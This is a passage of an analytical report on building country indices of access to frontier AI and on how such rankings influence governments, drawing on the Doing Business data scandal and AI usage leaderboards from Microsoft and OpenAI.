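An access index should therefore not treat a lack of domestic chips as a lack of access for ordinary users. The OECD's counts are more relevant to hospitals, governments and developers.

### DeepSeek and the choice of frontier

People in countries missing from American companies' lists still use AI. DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and releases its model weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, all of which are missing from OpenAI's list and Google's list for developers. DeepSeek has spread much less in North America and Europe, and hardly at all in Israel and South Korea, where other services already meet local needs.

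The unavailability of American services is a convincing explanation for those five countries but not for Africa, where Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high as in other regions. ChatGPT is available in every African country. Microsoft also points to DeepSeek being free and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. ChatGPT has a free version too, so price can't be the whole explanation, although DeepSeek gave free users its best model. Microsoft has no test that separates the effects of price and promotion.

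DeepSeek has not clearly made up for the missing services either. Microsoft estimates that AI use in late 2025 was 8.4% in Belarus and 22.4% in neighbouring Lithuania, and 6.1% in Cuba and 22.7% in the nearby Dominican Republic. These comparisons are only weak evidence, because Microsoft's data are weak in some of these countries and the neighbours differ in other ways.

Whether Russians have access to frontier AI depends on how close to the best a model has to be to count as frontier. If only the best model counts, Russians don't have access, but almost nobody did in late October, when Carbon was the best. Russia would score 1 if models nearly as good also counted, but so, probably, would almost every other country.

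Measuring the delay avoids choosing a cut-off:

frontier lag = today's date − date when the world's best model first reached the level of the best model people can now use

If the best model available in Ostrin performs as well as the world's best did seven months ago, Ostrin's lag is seven months. A yes-or-no indicator would give Ostrin a 0 if the builder allowed a lag of up to six months and a 1 if the builder allowed up to twelve. The lag also reflects changes that lists don't show. If American export controls slow Chinese developers further, the lag will grow in every country that depends on their models, even if OpenAI's list stays the same.

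The lag still depends on the test that defines the best model, and users don't always care about it. Munga reports that developers have built more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's, and argues that African developers choose models for their cost and flexibility rather than their ranking. Sunflower may serve a farmer who wants advice in a Ugandan language better than Carbon would. But a seven-month lag could be very harmful for someone defending a bank against attackers who use the newest models.

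## A worked index of access to frontier AI

A small index shows how much these choices matter. It measures access to frontier AI, defined as whether people in a country could now use one of the most capable models if they wanted to. It covers Singapore, the United States, Denmark, India, Nigeria and China. Its three components are whether a company offers such a model in the country, the price of the standard paid plan as a share of average monthly income, and the share of people online. It leaves out language, phones, payment cards and government blocks, so the result is an illustration and is too incomplete to cite as a ranking.

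### Eighteen inputs

The index uses ChatGPT as its test case because OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers the service. Availability follows the June 2026 list. The frontier model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, and the standard paid plan is ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. Incomes are the World Bank's 2025 gross national income per head, divided by 12. The internet shares come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

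| Country | ChatGPT offered | Monthly income per head | $20 as a share of it | People online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | yes | $6,813 | 0.29% | 97.4% (2025) |
| United States | yes | $7,401 | 0.27% | 94.7% (2024) |
| Denmark | yes | $6,433 | 0.31% | 99.8% (2024) |
| India | yes | $230 | 8.7% | 70.0% (2025) |
| Nigeria | yes | $113 | 17.6% | 41.2% (2024) |
| China | no | $1,186 | 1.7% | 91.8% (2025) |

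China's price is hypothetical, since OpenAI doesn't sell the plan there. The other prices ignore tax and any local discounts.

The incomes are estimates, and the World Bank warns that the 2025 figures may change as countries publish better ones. DataHub's *GNI per capita, Atlas method (current US$)* explains that the World Bank converts incomes into dollars at an exchange rate averaged over three years and adjusted for inflation. This smooths out sudden devaluations, but subscribers pay at today's rate. If the Nigerian naira suddenly lost a third of its value, a $20 plan would cost 50% more in naira, but the income figure would take years to reflect the full change.

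The internet shares are also too uncertain to justify their decimals. The Nigerian news site Tech Digest, also citing the ITU, gives 56% for India and 39% for Nigeria. If we used 56%, India's scores, given below, would fall by about 0.05, but its rank would stay the same.

Scoring availability as a simple "yes" leaves out the most detail. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, a programming tool, but need a Pro plan to use it in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists Pro plans at $100 and $200. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reported a similar limit at Anthropic in July: Claude Pro subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, while the more expensive Max plan included it. The index counts this partial access as full availability.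 A stricter index would use the $100 plan, which costs 43% of average income in India and 88% in Nigeria.

### Two rankings from the same data

Availability scores 1 or 0, and the online score is simply the share of people online. For price, a free plan scores 1 and a plan that costs 20% of average income or more scores 0:

price score = (20% − price as a share of income) / 20%

The 20% ceiling has no theoretical basis. It gives Nigeria, where the plan is least affordable, a score just above zero, much as UNDP once set the HDI's minimum income at Zimbabwe's level.

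India's price score is (20 − 8.7) / 20, or 0.565. The arithmetic mean of India's three scores is (1 + 0.565 + 0.700) / 3 = 0.755, and the geometric mean is (1 × 0.565 × 0.700)^(1/3) = 0.734.

| Country | Availability | Price | Online | Arithmetic mean | Rank | Geometric mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 2 | 0.986 | 2 |
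| United States | 1 | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.978 | 3 | 0.978 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 0.565 | 0.700 | 0.755 | 4 | 0.734 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 0.118 | 0.412 | 0.510 | 6 | 0.365 | 5 |
| China | 0 | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.611 | 5 | 0.000 | 6 |

Changing the type of mean swaps China and Nigeria but leaves the first four places unchanged. Denmark leads the United States by only 0.016, entirely because a larger share of its people are online.

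### Changing one choice at a time

Most pairs of countries stay in the same order whatever the weights or scaling. Singapore, the United States and Denmark each do better than India and Nigeria on price and connection, and no worse on availability. They beat China on all three components. India does at least as well as Nigeria on all three. Only the order of the top three and China's position relative to India and Nigeria can change. Any stability in this ranking therefore comes mostly from choosing countries that are very far apart, and an index of six middle-income countries would probably be much less stable.

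Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others the same. Each cell gives the rank with the arithmetic mean, then the rank with the geometric mean.

| Change | Denmark | Singapore | United States | India | Nigeria | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Half the weight on availability | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
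| Half the weight on price | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Half the weight on people online | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| Price ceiling of 10% | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 (tie) | 5 / 5 (tie) |
| Price ceiling of 50% | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| 90% online counts as everyone | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
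| Logarithm of price | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| Free plan | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| Chinese models count as frontier | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 4 |
| **Best and worst rank** | 1–3 | 2 | 1–3 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 4–6 |

**Weights.** With the arithmetic mean, Nigeria overtakes China if availability has more than about 39% of the weight, and China overtakes India if it has less than about 22%. In both cases, the other two components share the remaining weight equally.

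**Goalposts.** In the arithmetic ranking, China beats Nigeria only if the price ceiling is between about 3% and 32% of income. With a higher ceiling, even Nigeria's price gets a tolerable score, and with a lower one, China's price scores badly too. A ceiling of 8% also puts China ahead of India, by 0.569 to 0.567. An index builder who wanted a particular order could find a round-number ceiling that produced it.

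Choosing a cheaper plan has the same effect as raising the ceiling. OpenAI's $8 Go plan went on sale in January 2026 in every country where ChatGPT is available, according to the AI news site TestingCatalog. Using it instead of the $20 plan gives exactly the same scores as raising the ceiling from 20% to 50%.

Treating 90% online as full coverage reverses the order of the top three. This cut-off is defensible, since infants do not use chatbots. All three countries then get the maximum score for connection, so tiny differences in price decide their order. The United States gets 0.9955, Singapore 0.9951 and Denmark 0.9948. Denmark falls from first place to third, but the gaps are too small for the change in rank to be informative.

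Scoring price on a logarithmic scale requires a lowest price above zero, here 0.1% of income. India's price score then falls from 0.565 to 0.157 and China's from 0.916 to 0.467. Nigeria moves ahead of China in the arithmetic ranking, by 0.479 to 0.462. A logarithm is hard to justify here because it gives the same credit for halving the price from 0.3% to 0.15% of income as for halving it from 18% to 9%. The first change makes almost no difference to a Dane, but the second could matter a lot to a Nigerian.

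Singapore comes second in every row only because the table changes one choice at a time. It stays second if price enters as a logarithm or has half the weight, but with both changes the arithmetic mean puts Singapore (0.8919) behind the United States (0.8929) and Denmark (0.8925).

Using the free plan's price of zero raises Nigeria's arithmetic mean from 0.510 to 0.804 and its geometric mean from 0.365 to 0.744, but the index then no longer measures access to the frontier. When Astra reached Plus, Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* reported that OpenAI had not announced whether free users would get it. In the previous generation, free users got only a lighter model, Luna. If the index counted only Astra, all six countries would score 0 for availability on the free plan.

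**Chinese models.** If models a few months behind the best count as frontier, China scores 1 for availability and comes fourth under either mean, just behind the United States. This ranking still uses the table's $20 price, although DeepSeek's chatbot is free.

Changing the definition of "frontier" affects the scores most, raising China's arithmetic mean from 0.611 to 0.945 and its geometric mean from 0 to 0.944. The 90% cut-off for connection moves two countries by two places each in the ranking but changes no score by more than 0.03. The treatment of price matters most for Nigeria, whose geometric mean is 0 with a 10% ceiling and 0.744 with the free plan.

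### Can one component make up for another?

China and Nigeria swap places because an arithmetic mean lets good scores on two components make up for a zero on the third. Whether that is acceptable depends on what access means for a single person, for whom the components don't offset one another at all. A Nigerian with no connection gains nothing from a lower price, and a well-paid engineer in Shanghai with fast broadband still can't sign up for Plus.

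The arithmetic mean can therefore produce absurd scores. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, every country would have scored 0 for availability in an index based on that model. With the price and connection scores above, Denmark's arithmetic mean would still have been 0.66, although nobody there could use the model.

The geometric mean correctly gives Denmark 0 in that case, but it can make access look better than it is. If OpenAI made Plus free in Nigeria, at most 41.2% of Nigerians could use it, because the rest are offline. Nigeria's geometric mean would be 0.744, because taking the cube root raises the score, and most readers would take that to mean access was fairly good. Multiplying the three scores without taking a root ranks the countries in the same order and gives Nigeria 0.412, the maximum share of people who could use the plan.

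The product is generally meaningful only if every score is a share of people. The price score isn't, but it could be replaced with an estimate of the share who can pay. If people can spend up to 10% of their income on the plan, they need an income of at least $2,400 a year to buy it. If incomes are log-normal, with the same fairly high inequality as in the earlier example of Torvia and Ostrin, a rough estimate is that 41% of Indians and 13% of Nigerians could pay. The World Bank's *Nigeria* estimates that 69.6% of Nigerians lived on less than $4.20 a day in 2025. That poverty line is in dollars adjusted for local prices, so it can't be compared directly with the price of a $20 subscription, but it makes it very unlikely that the typical Nigerian could pay.

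In India, 70% of people are online and about 41% could pay. How many satisfy both conditions depends on how far they are the same people:

| Who can pay in India | Share with access |
|---|---|
| Offline people as far as possible | 11% |
| Online and offline people equally often | 29% |
| Only people who are online | 41% |

The middle row is the product, 0.41 × 0.70. The last row is the smaller of the two shares, as a weakest-component rule would give. The true figure is probably close to the last row, because most Indians who can spend $20 a month on a chatbot are already online.

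If being able to pay were unrelated to being online, India could raise access from 29% to 33% either by getting 80% of people online or by making the plan affordable to 47%. A government could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper. Progress on one condition can therefore replace progress on the other across a population, even though each person needs to meet both. But if everyone who can pay is already online, extending the network adds nobody, and access would rise only with a lower price or higher incomes.

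For a measure of how many people have access now, a multiplicative or weakest-component rule is therefore clearly better than an arithmetic mean.

### The case against zeros

Critics of multiplicative rules can point to China, which scores 0, the same as North Korea, because OpenAI's list omits both. If OpenAI opened its service to both countries tomorrow, nine in ten people in China would be online and the plan would cost 1.7% of average income there, while almost nobody in North Korea could connect. The scores don't reflect how much closer China is to having access. China's score would also stay at 0 if it connected everyone who is still offline.

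The 0 for availability is also slightly wrong, because some people in China reach ChatGPT through VPNs. An index builder might replace it with a small number, but the ranking then depends on the number chosen. With 0.01, China's geometric mean is 0.20, well below Nigeria's 0.365. With 0.1 it is 0.44, above Nigeria's. The order changes at about 0.058, and nobody has good enough data on VPN use to choose between these values.

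A price ceiling produces zeros that are harder to defend. With a ceiling of 10%, Nigeria's geometric mean is 0, the same as China's, even though anyone in Nigeria with a connection and enough money can subscribe. With the $100 plan and the original ceiling, India also scores 0. These zeros mean only that the price is too high for someone on the average income. Replacing the price score with the share of people who can pay removes these zeros, because even in the poorest countries a few people can afford the plan.

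The zero for availability, by contrast, is correct, because OpenAI offers the model to nobody in China. The objection to it applies to publishing any single number, and printing the three components beside the total would resolve most of it. Readers could then see that China lacks only the service, while North Korea also lacks the connections and the income. An arithmetic mean is better suited to measuring how far a country is from access, which is also worth knowing, but that measure should have another name, such as "readiness".

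### Where access and use part company

Anthropic's AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, can serve as a comparison. Its August 2025 values are older than most of the inputs here, and it covers a different company's chatbot.

| Country | Access (geometric mean) | AI Usage Index |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.994 | 2.31 |
| Singapore | 0.986 | 4.57 |
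| United States | 0.978 | 3.62 |
| India | 0.734 | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.365 | 0.20 |
| China | 0.000 | no value |

Both measures put the three rich countries first, then India, then Nigeria, and a ranking by income would look nearly the same.

Among the rich countries, access does not explain the differences in use. Singapore's use per head is twice Denmark's, although Denmark scores slightly higher for access. Some of the gap may come from which chatbot people prefer, or from comparing a city with a whole country. But about half of Danes also had access to AI without using it. Nearly everyone in Denmark is online and the plan costs 0.3% of average income, yet only 48% used generative AI in Eurostat's survey.

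India's access score is about three quarters of Denmark's, but Indians use Claude less than an eighth as much per head. The cube root narrows the gap between their scores. If 41% of Indians could use a frontier model, access would be about 2.4 times as common in Denmark, which would leave most of the gap in use unexplained. The rest could come from weaker performance in Indian languages, less office work or a preference for ChatGPT, none of which the index includes.

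China's access score is 0, but Microsoft estimates AI use there at 16.3% for late 2025, which is probably too low. The score measures access to one American company's model, not to AI in general, so labelling the index "access to AI" would be wrong even though the calculation is correct. If Chinese models are counted, China's geometric mean is 0.944, which is compatible with the usage figure.

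## How rankings change what governments do

Governments respond to rankings, including badly flawed ones. The best evidence comes from the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how quickly and cheaply people could start and run a company there. The Bank published full rankings from the 2006 edition through the 2020 edition, then closed the series in 2021 after an outside inquiry into altered data. No AI index seems to have had nearly as much scrutiny, so Doing Business is the best available guide to how AI rankings might affect governments.

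### An experiment with investors

Countries with a high Doing Business rank attract more foreign investment, but investors may be responding to the conditions behind the rank rather than the rank itself. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested the effect of the rank alone with an experiment. They described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals, giving its growth (7%), inflation (6%), unemployment (10%) and income per head ($6,000). One group got only these figures. A second group also read that the country ranked 30th on Doing Business, and a third that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

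| Comparison | Difference in rating | p-value | Difference with controls | p-value with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th against 130th | 1.13 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.004 |
| No rank against 130th | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 0.096 |
| 30th against no rank | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the rank had no effect. A bad rank deterred investors, but a good rank had little more effect than no rank.

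Doshi and colleagues write that the second comparison is significant at the 1% level in all their tests, which their table contradicts. The version with controls is the weaker test, though, because one control is where people guessed the country was. They guessed after seeing the rank, so the guess may reflect the rank.

The experiment probably exaggerates the real-world effect, because investors with only four or five facts about a country will give each one a lot of weight. Doshi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a better rank brings in more money. The returns people said they would want on the investment varied widely and did not differ significantly between the groups.

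### Reforms before and after the ranking

Doshi and colleagues also tested whether governments cut red tape faster once the Bank began ranking them. They used four measures of starting a company in 134 countries: the number of procedures, the days they take, their cost and the minimum capital. In simplified form, their model is

ln y_t = a + ρ ln y_(t−1) + βR_t + γt + controls

where y is one of the four measures, a differs by country, t is the year, and R is 1 from 2006 onwards and 0 before. The γt term allows for a steady trend that would have continued without the ranking.

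The ranking is associated with a fall of about 2% in procedures and 5% in cost, both significant only at the 10% level. There is no clear break for days or capital. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, but these estimates cover only the first year. Each year's value depends partly on the previous year's, so the total effect on ln y approaches β/(1 − ρ), where β is the first-year effect and ρ is the coefficient on the previous year's ln y. Their estimates imply that procedures eventually fall by about 9% and costs by about 15%.

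The main weakness is that the Bank ranked all the countries at once, so there are no unranked countries for comparison. Anything else that sped up deregulation after 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. The comparison could also understate the ranking's effect. The Bank had put its data online in 2002 and named the best and worst performers in 2005, so some governments may have reacted before 2006.

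By 2015, more than 50 countries had a committee that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Each reform raised countries with a committee by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that the committees chose reforms that counted toward the ranking. But Doshi and colleagues didn't know when the committees began, so some may have been set up after the reforms. Governments determined to raise their rank would also be more likely to set up a committee.

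Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons reported a similar pattern in 2015, finding that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the US government's annual report on it covered them, and also if the report placed them on a watch list. Reputation isn't the only pressure, since the United States can restrict aid to countries with the lowest grade.

### Voters, officials and rivals in India

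Governments also worry about audiences other than investors. Voters may punish a poor rank, ministers and civil servants may feel that it reflects on their competence, and governments dislike trailing a rival. In 2005 World Bank staff explained the appeal of a single rank by comparing it to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

Doshi and colleagues looked at 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed Doing Business. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted the country to rise from 109th to 40th. Russia had ordered a rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

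In India, the rankings affected both election campaigns and policy. Narendra Modi criticised the government of the day for India's low rank before winning the 2014 election, then promised to reach 50th place and later 30th. About a month after he launched the effort, officials had 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also created a ranking of India's own states, and the finance minister used one state's 21st place to attack an opponent in that state's election.

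A second experiment tested the effect of rivalry. Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied what they said about China. Hearing that China ranked high made people attach more importance to India's rank.

Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer anyway. The ranking influenced which reforms his government chose, but it is much less clear that those reforms helped. India climbed 30 places in one year, to 100th, but Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, attributed the rise to a change in the Bank's method rather than to reform. Doshi and colleagues also cite a study which found that the Bank's indicators, which describe the law, were largely unrelated to what firms said had happened to them. Some firms in low-ranked countries got building permits faster than firms in high-ranked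 ones. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing the law, even if builders waited just as long for permits.

### How the Bank's data changed

Doubts about the ranking became public in January 2018, when the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, criticised it. The Center for Global Development said Romer had clear cases of new methods changing countries' ranks, but it had seen no direct evidence of the political manipulation he had also implied. The Bank then circulated a clarification in which Romer denied having meant to allege manipulation (World Bank, 2018).

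Staff internally reported irregularities in two editions in June 2020. The Bank paused the series, and its own review concluded that the published data for four countries were wrong. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the errors had happened. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

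| Edition | Country | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Better figures for starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | Up nearly one point, from 85th to 78th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | More credit for legal rights, less time to comply with a new tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Matching change for a similar tax | Same rank |
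| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms not counted | Down nearly two points, off the list of top improvers |

China's case is the best documented. In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the new edition ranked China 85th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data. China would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled out adding the data for political reasons. Another idea was to use whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

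The team then looked for individual figures that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the least effect on other countries. One of them concerned a law that existed only in China, so a more generous reading helped no other country. Three such changes raised China's score by less than a point, but so many countries had similar scores that this moved it up seven places, back to exactly 78th.

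The altered figures could also affect other rankings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists three well-known indices that used Doing Business data, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index.

Machen and colleagues blamed pressure from above and a fear of retaliation among staff. They also identified a conflict of interest, because the Bank sold advice to governments, some of it on how to do better in Doing Business. Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of advice. They warned that this could look like a "pay-to-play scheme", though they did not find that any government had bought a rank. They said their findings did not imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials.

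### What the accused replied

Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time the findings came out, disagreed "fundamentally" with them in a statement published by the IMF (2021). She then wrote to the IMF's board that it was "simply untrue" that she had played a key role in the changes to China's rank, according to Bloomberg News' *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021).

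Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered any improper change, but thought the aides were probably trying to do what they believed he wanted.

The third person was Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was advising Georgieva in 2017 and later ran the department responsible for the report. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition and did not remember an email in which he had approved its publication. Machen and colleagues didn't believe the denial, partly because door records showed that he was in the Bank's Washington offices when he said he had mostly been in London. Djankov said that two officials in the Bank's Middle East department had pushed to change Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Those officials denied suggesting that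 Jordan should lose first place. Djankov also defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms, because he doubted that they were real.

The IMF's board met eight times over the matter. It concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021). The United States agreed that there was no basis for changing the IMF's leadership without further direct evidence, though U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) also says that the findings raised legitimate concerns.

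The remaining dispute is mainly about who was responsible. For judging rankings, it matters more how easy the changes were. A composite index with dozens of debatable inputs offers many defensible ways to move a country by a few places, so nobody had to invent a figure for China.

### What replaced Doing Business

Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits, keeping draft ranks within the team, separating the team from advisory work and giving outside researchers the underlying data. The Bank closed Doing Business in September 2021 and launched its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), in October 2024, starting with 50 economies. It has written rules for handling B-READY data, and it publishes the detailed data and tools for reproducing the scores. B-READY also surveys firms to measure how things work in practice, which answers one of the oldest objections to Doing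 Business.

The biggest change is that B-READY has no overall ranking. It scores each economy separately on its rules, its public services and their efficiency in practice, and on ten topics. In 2013, an outside panel had recommended dropping the overall rank, but Kim kept it, calling the report "core to our mission" in a World Bank (2013) statement.

Doing Business probably had so much influence because journalists and ministers like the simplicity of a single rank. That simplicity also makes it worthwhile to lobby for a rise of seven places. B-READY has no overall rank, so it should attract less lobbying but also less attention from journalists and ministers, although anyone can still average its scores and rank countries by the result.

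### The Human Development Index and the ICT Development Index

In at least a few documented cases, the HDI has affected who gets money. In the early 2000s, Brazil's federal government used a municipal version of the index to direct social spending, through its Alvorada programme, to places scoring 0.5 or less. Merck's drug discounts also depended on a country's HDI category. UNDP has supported hundreds of national and regional human development reports since 1992, many of which calculate the index for provinces or districts.

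The HDI may have persuaded governments to care more about health and schooling and less about income, but no study seems to test this larger claim as Doshi and colleagues tested Doing Business. A report shows that officials calculated the index, but it isn't evidence that they spent money differently because of it. The dispute over the HDI's implied trade-offs would matter in practice mainly if governments chose policies to raise their HDI scores, and there is little evidence that they do.

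The ITU compiles the ICT Development Index from figures on phones and internet use, and the 2017 edition ranked 176 economies. The ITU then planned to switch to a new set of 14 indicators, but it called off the 2018 edition because too few countries had the data. For years, its member states could not agree on a replacement. The index returned in December 2023 with 10 indicators and 169 economies, and it gave scores out of 100 instead of ranks. Governments can therefore stop an index that needs their approval. A company can rank countries without their approval, so its ranking is harder to block, but the countries have no say in the method.

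### AI ranks as targets

Several governments have set targets for their country's AI ranking. Uzbekistan's AI strategy of October 2024 aims for the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. Oxford Insights changed most of the index's framework a year later, so a top-50 rank no longer measures quite the same thing as when Uzbekistan set the target.

Other strategies don't name an index, so governments can pick whichever one suits them. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims to place the country in the top 15 in AI by 2030. It had already met that target on Tortoise's 2024 index, where a spending pledge helped it rank 14th. On Microsoft's ranking for the second quarter of 2026, it was 25th even after rising five places, according to InfoQuest.

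Vietnam's 2021 strategy aimed to rank in the top 60 by 2025 and the top 50 by 2030, again without naming an index. If the government uses the 2025 Oxford Insights ranking, the correction that moved Vietnam from 57th to 45th met the 2030 target five years early.

These targets show that governments pay attention to AI rankings, but not that the rankings changed any policy, since a government that cares enough about AI to write a strategy would probably have spent money on it anyway.

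### The Emirates and Microsoft's leaderboard

Microsoft calls its ranking of countries by AI use the National AI Leaderboard. Its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the United States had "finally started to move up", from 24th to 21st. World Bank staff described much the same appeal to competition in 2005.

The United Arab Emirates has ranked first in every edition, and its government publicises this. The official UAE Government portal listed the result as news alongside the country's places in another AI index and a happiness ranking. In May 2026 the state news agency called passing 70% "a genuine turning point", in an article that Sharjah 24 republished as *Microsoft* (2026). After the next edition, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) again led with the country's first place.

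This evidence shows only that the government used the ranking for publicity. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, eight years before Microsoft's first ranking, so the ranking can't explain why the government took up AI. The portal's list also includes a plan to use AI agents across half of government sectors within two years, but it doesn't link the plan to Microsoft's figures.

Microsoft draws a policy lesson from the ranking, saying that the leading countries invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. The lesson is plausible but untested, because Microsoft doesn't check how many countries made the same investments and still rank low. Microsoft also sells cloud services, training and office software, so it would benefit if governments took the advice.

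The United Arab Emirates ranks first, and its government is also a Microsoft customer. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, across the emirate's government. The Dubai Media Office describes a partnership with Microsoft to train a million people in AI. A press release on Zawya presents the first-place ranking alongside Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the country. Amr Kamel, Microsoft's general manager in the UAE, spoke for the company on both the ranking and the Copilot contract.

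There is no evidence that Microsoft has adjusted a figure to please the Emirates or anyone else. The country's high rank is also plausible, because *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* (Ata) reports that the World Bank places it in the top ten for use of ChatGPT, a rival's chatbot. But there was no public evidence against Doing Business in 2017 either, and Microsoft's figures are harder for outsiders to check because the company doesn't publish the inputs for each country.

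### OpenAI's gaps and OpenAI's programme

OpenAI connects its measurements to its sales more directly. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) cites the threefold gap in reasoning between leading and lagging countries and continues: "That's why we launched OpenAI for Countries last year". George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme, which offers governments help with schools, health services, skills, cybersecurity and start-ups. OpenAI had partnerships in 11 countries by January 2026.

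Those partnerships existed before OpenAI published the gaps, so publication can't have caused them. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* later took the same approach, combining new figures on EU countries with training for 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses and more ways for governments to work with OpenAI.

Osborne says that the gaps "already translate into real productivity gains". The report behind the essay has weaker evidence, a survey in which workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work is better suited to AI may both use more of these features and report saving more time. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, makes a similar objection. It also points out that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use and can't see how much people use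 its competitors' models. OpenAI worries that 19% of active users on its plan for large companies have never tried data analysis, but the article replies that some of them may have no data to analyse.

The measure is also a poor way to judge whether the programme works, because buying ChatGPT Plus for more people could make a country look worse. Velmar had 50,000 subscribers who each used 300,000 reasoning tokens a month. If its government paid for another 450,000 people, who used 40,000 each, total use would more than double, from 15 billion tokens to 33 billion. But the average per subscriber would fall from 300,000 to 66,000, putting Velmar below Torvia's 100,000.

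### When the seller keeps the score

A company that ranks its customers has reasons to flatter the good ones and worry the rest. It can do both without altering any data, by choosing what to measure, which comparison to put in the headline and which remedy to recommend. In a mild example, OpenAI described reasoning per subscriber as use "per person", which makes the gap sound like a problem for whole populations.

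Microsoft answers criticism of its measure by saying that "no single metric is perfect" and that it uses the strongest one available for comparing countries. This is a good defence for much of Africa and Asia, where few governments have surveyed AI use and only the companies hold the records. If the companies stopped publishing, researchers would know less and would still depend on the companies for data. The defence is weak in Europe, where Eurostat's household survey offers an alternative.

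Holding the only data is also a reason to be more open. Most of the safeguards that Machen and colleagues proposed for the World Bank would work for a company. Microsoft could show its country inputs in confidence to outside auditors, such as the Joint Research Centre, announce changes of method before it knows how they affect ranks, and keep draft results away from its sales teams. Anthropic goes further than Microsoft in one respect by publishing the dataset behind its country figures, which allowed outsiders to find the odd result for the Seychelles.

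No published study seems to show that an AI ranking has changed a law, a budget or a government's choice of supplier. The faulty Oxford Insights ranking of December 2025 offers a rare chance to look for an effect, because for about a month, mistakes unrelated to their policies put some countries several places too high or too low. If rankings matter, governments ranked too low should have reacted differently from those ranked too high. A month is too short for new laws, but long enough for press releases, questions in parliament and requests for advice on how to climb.
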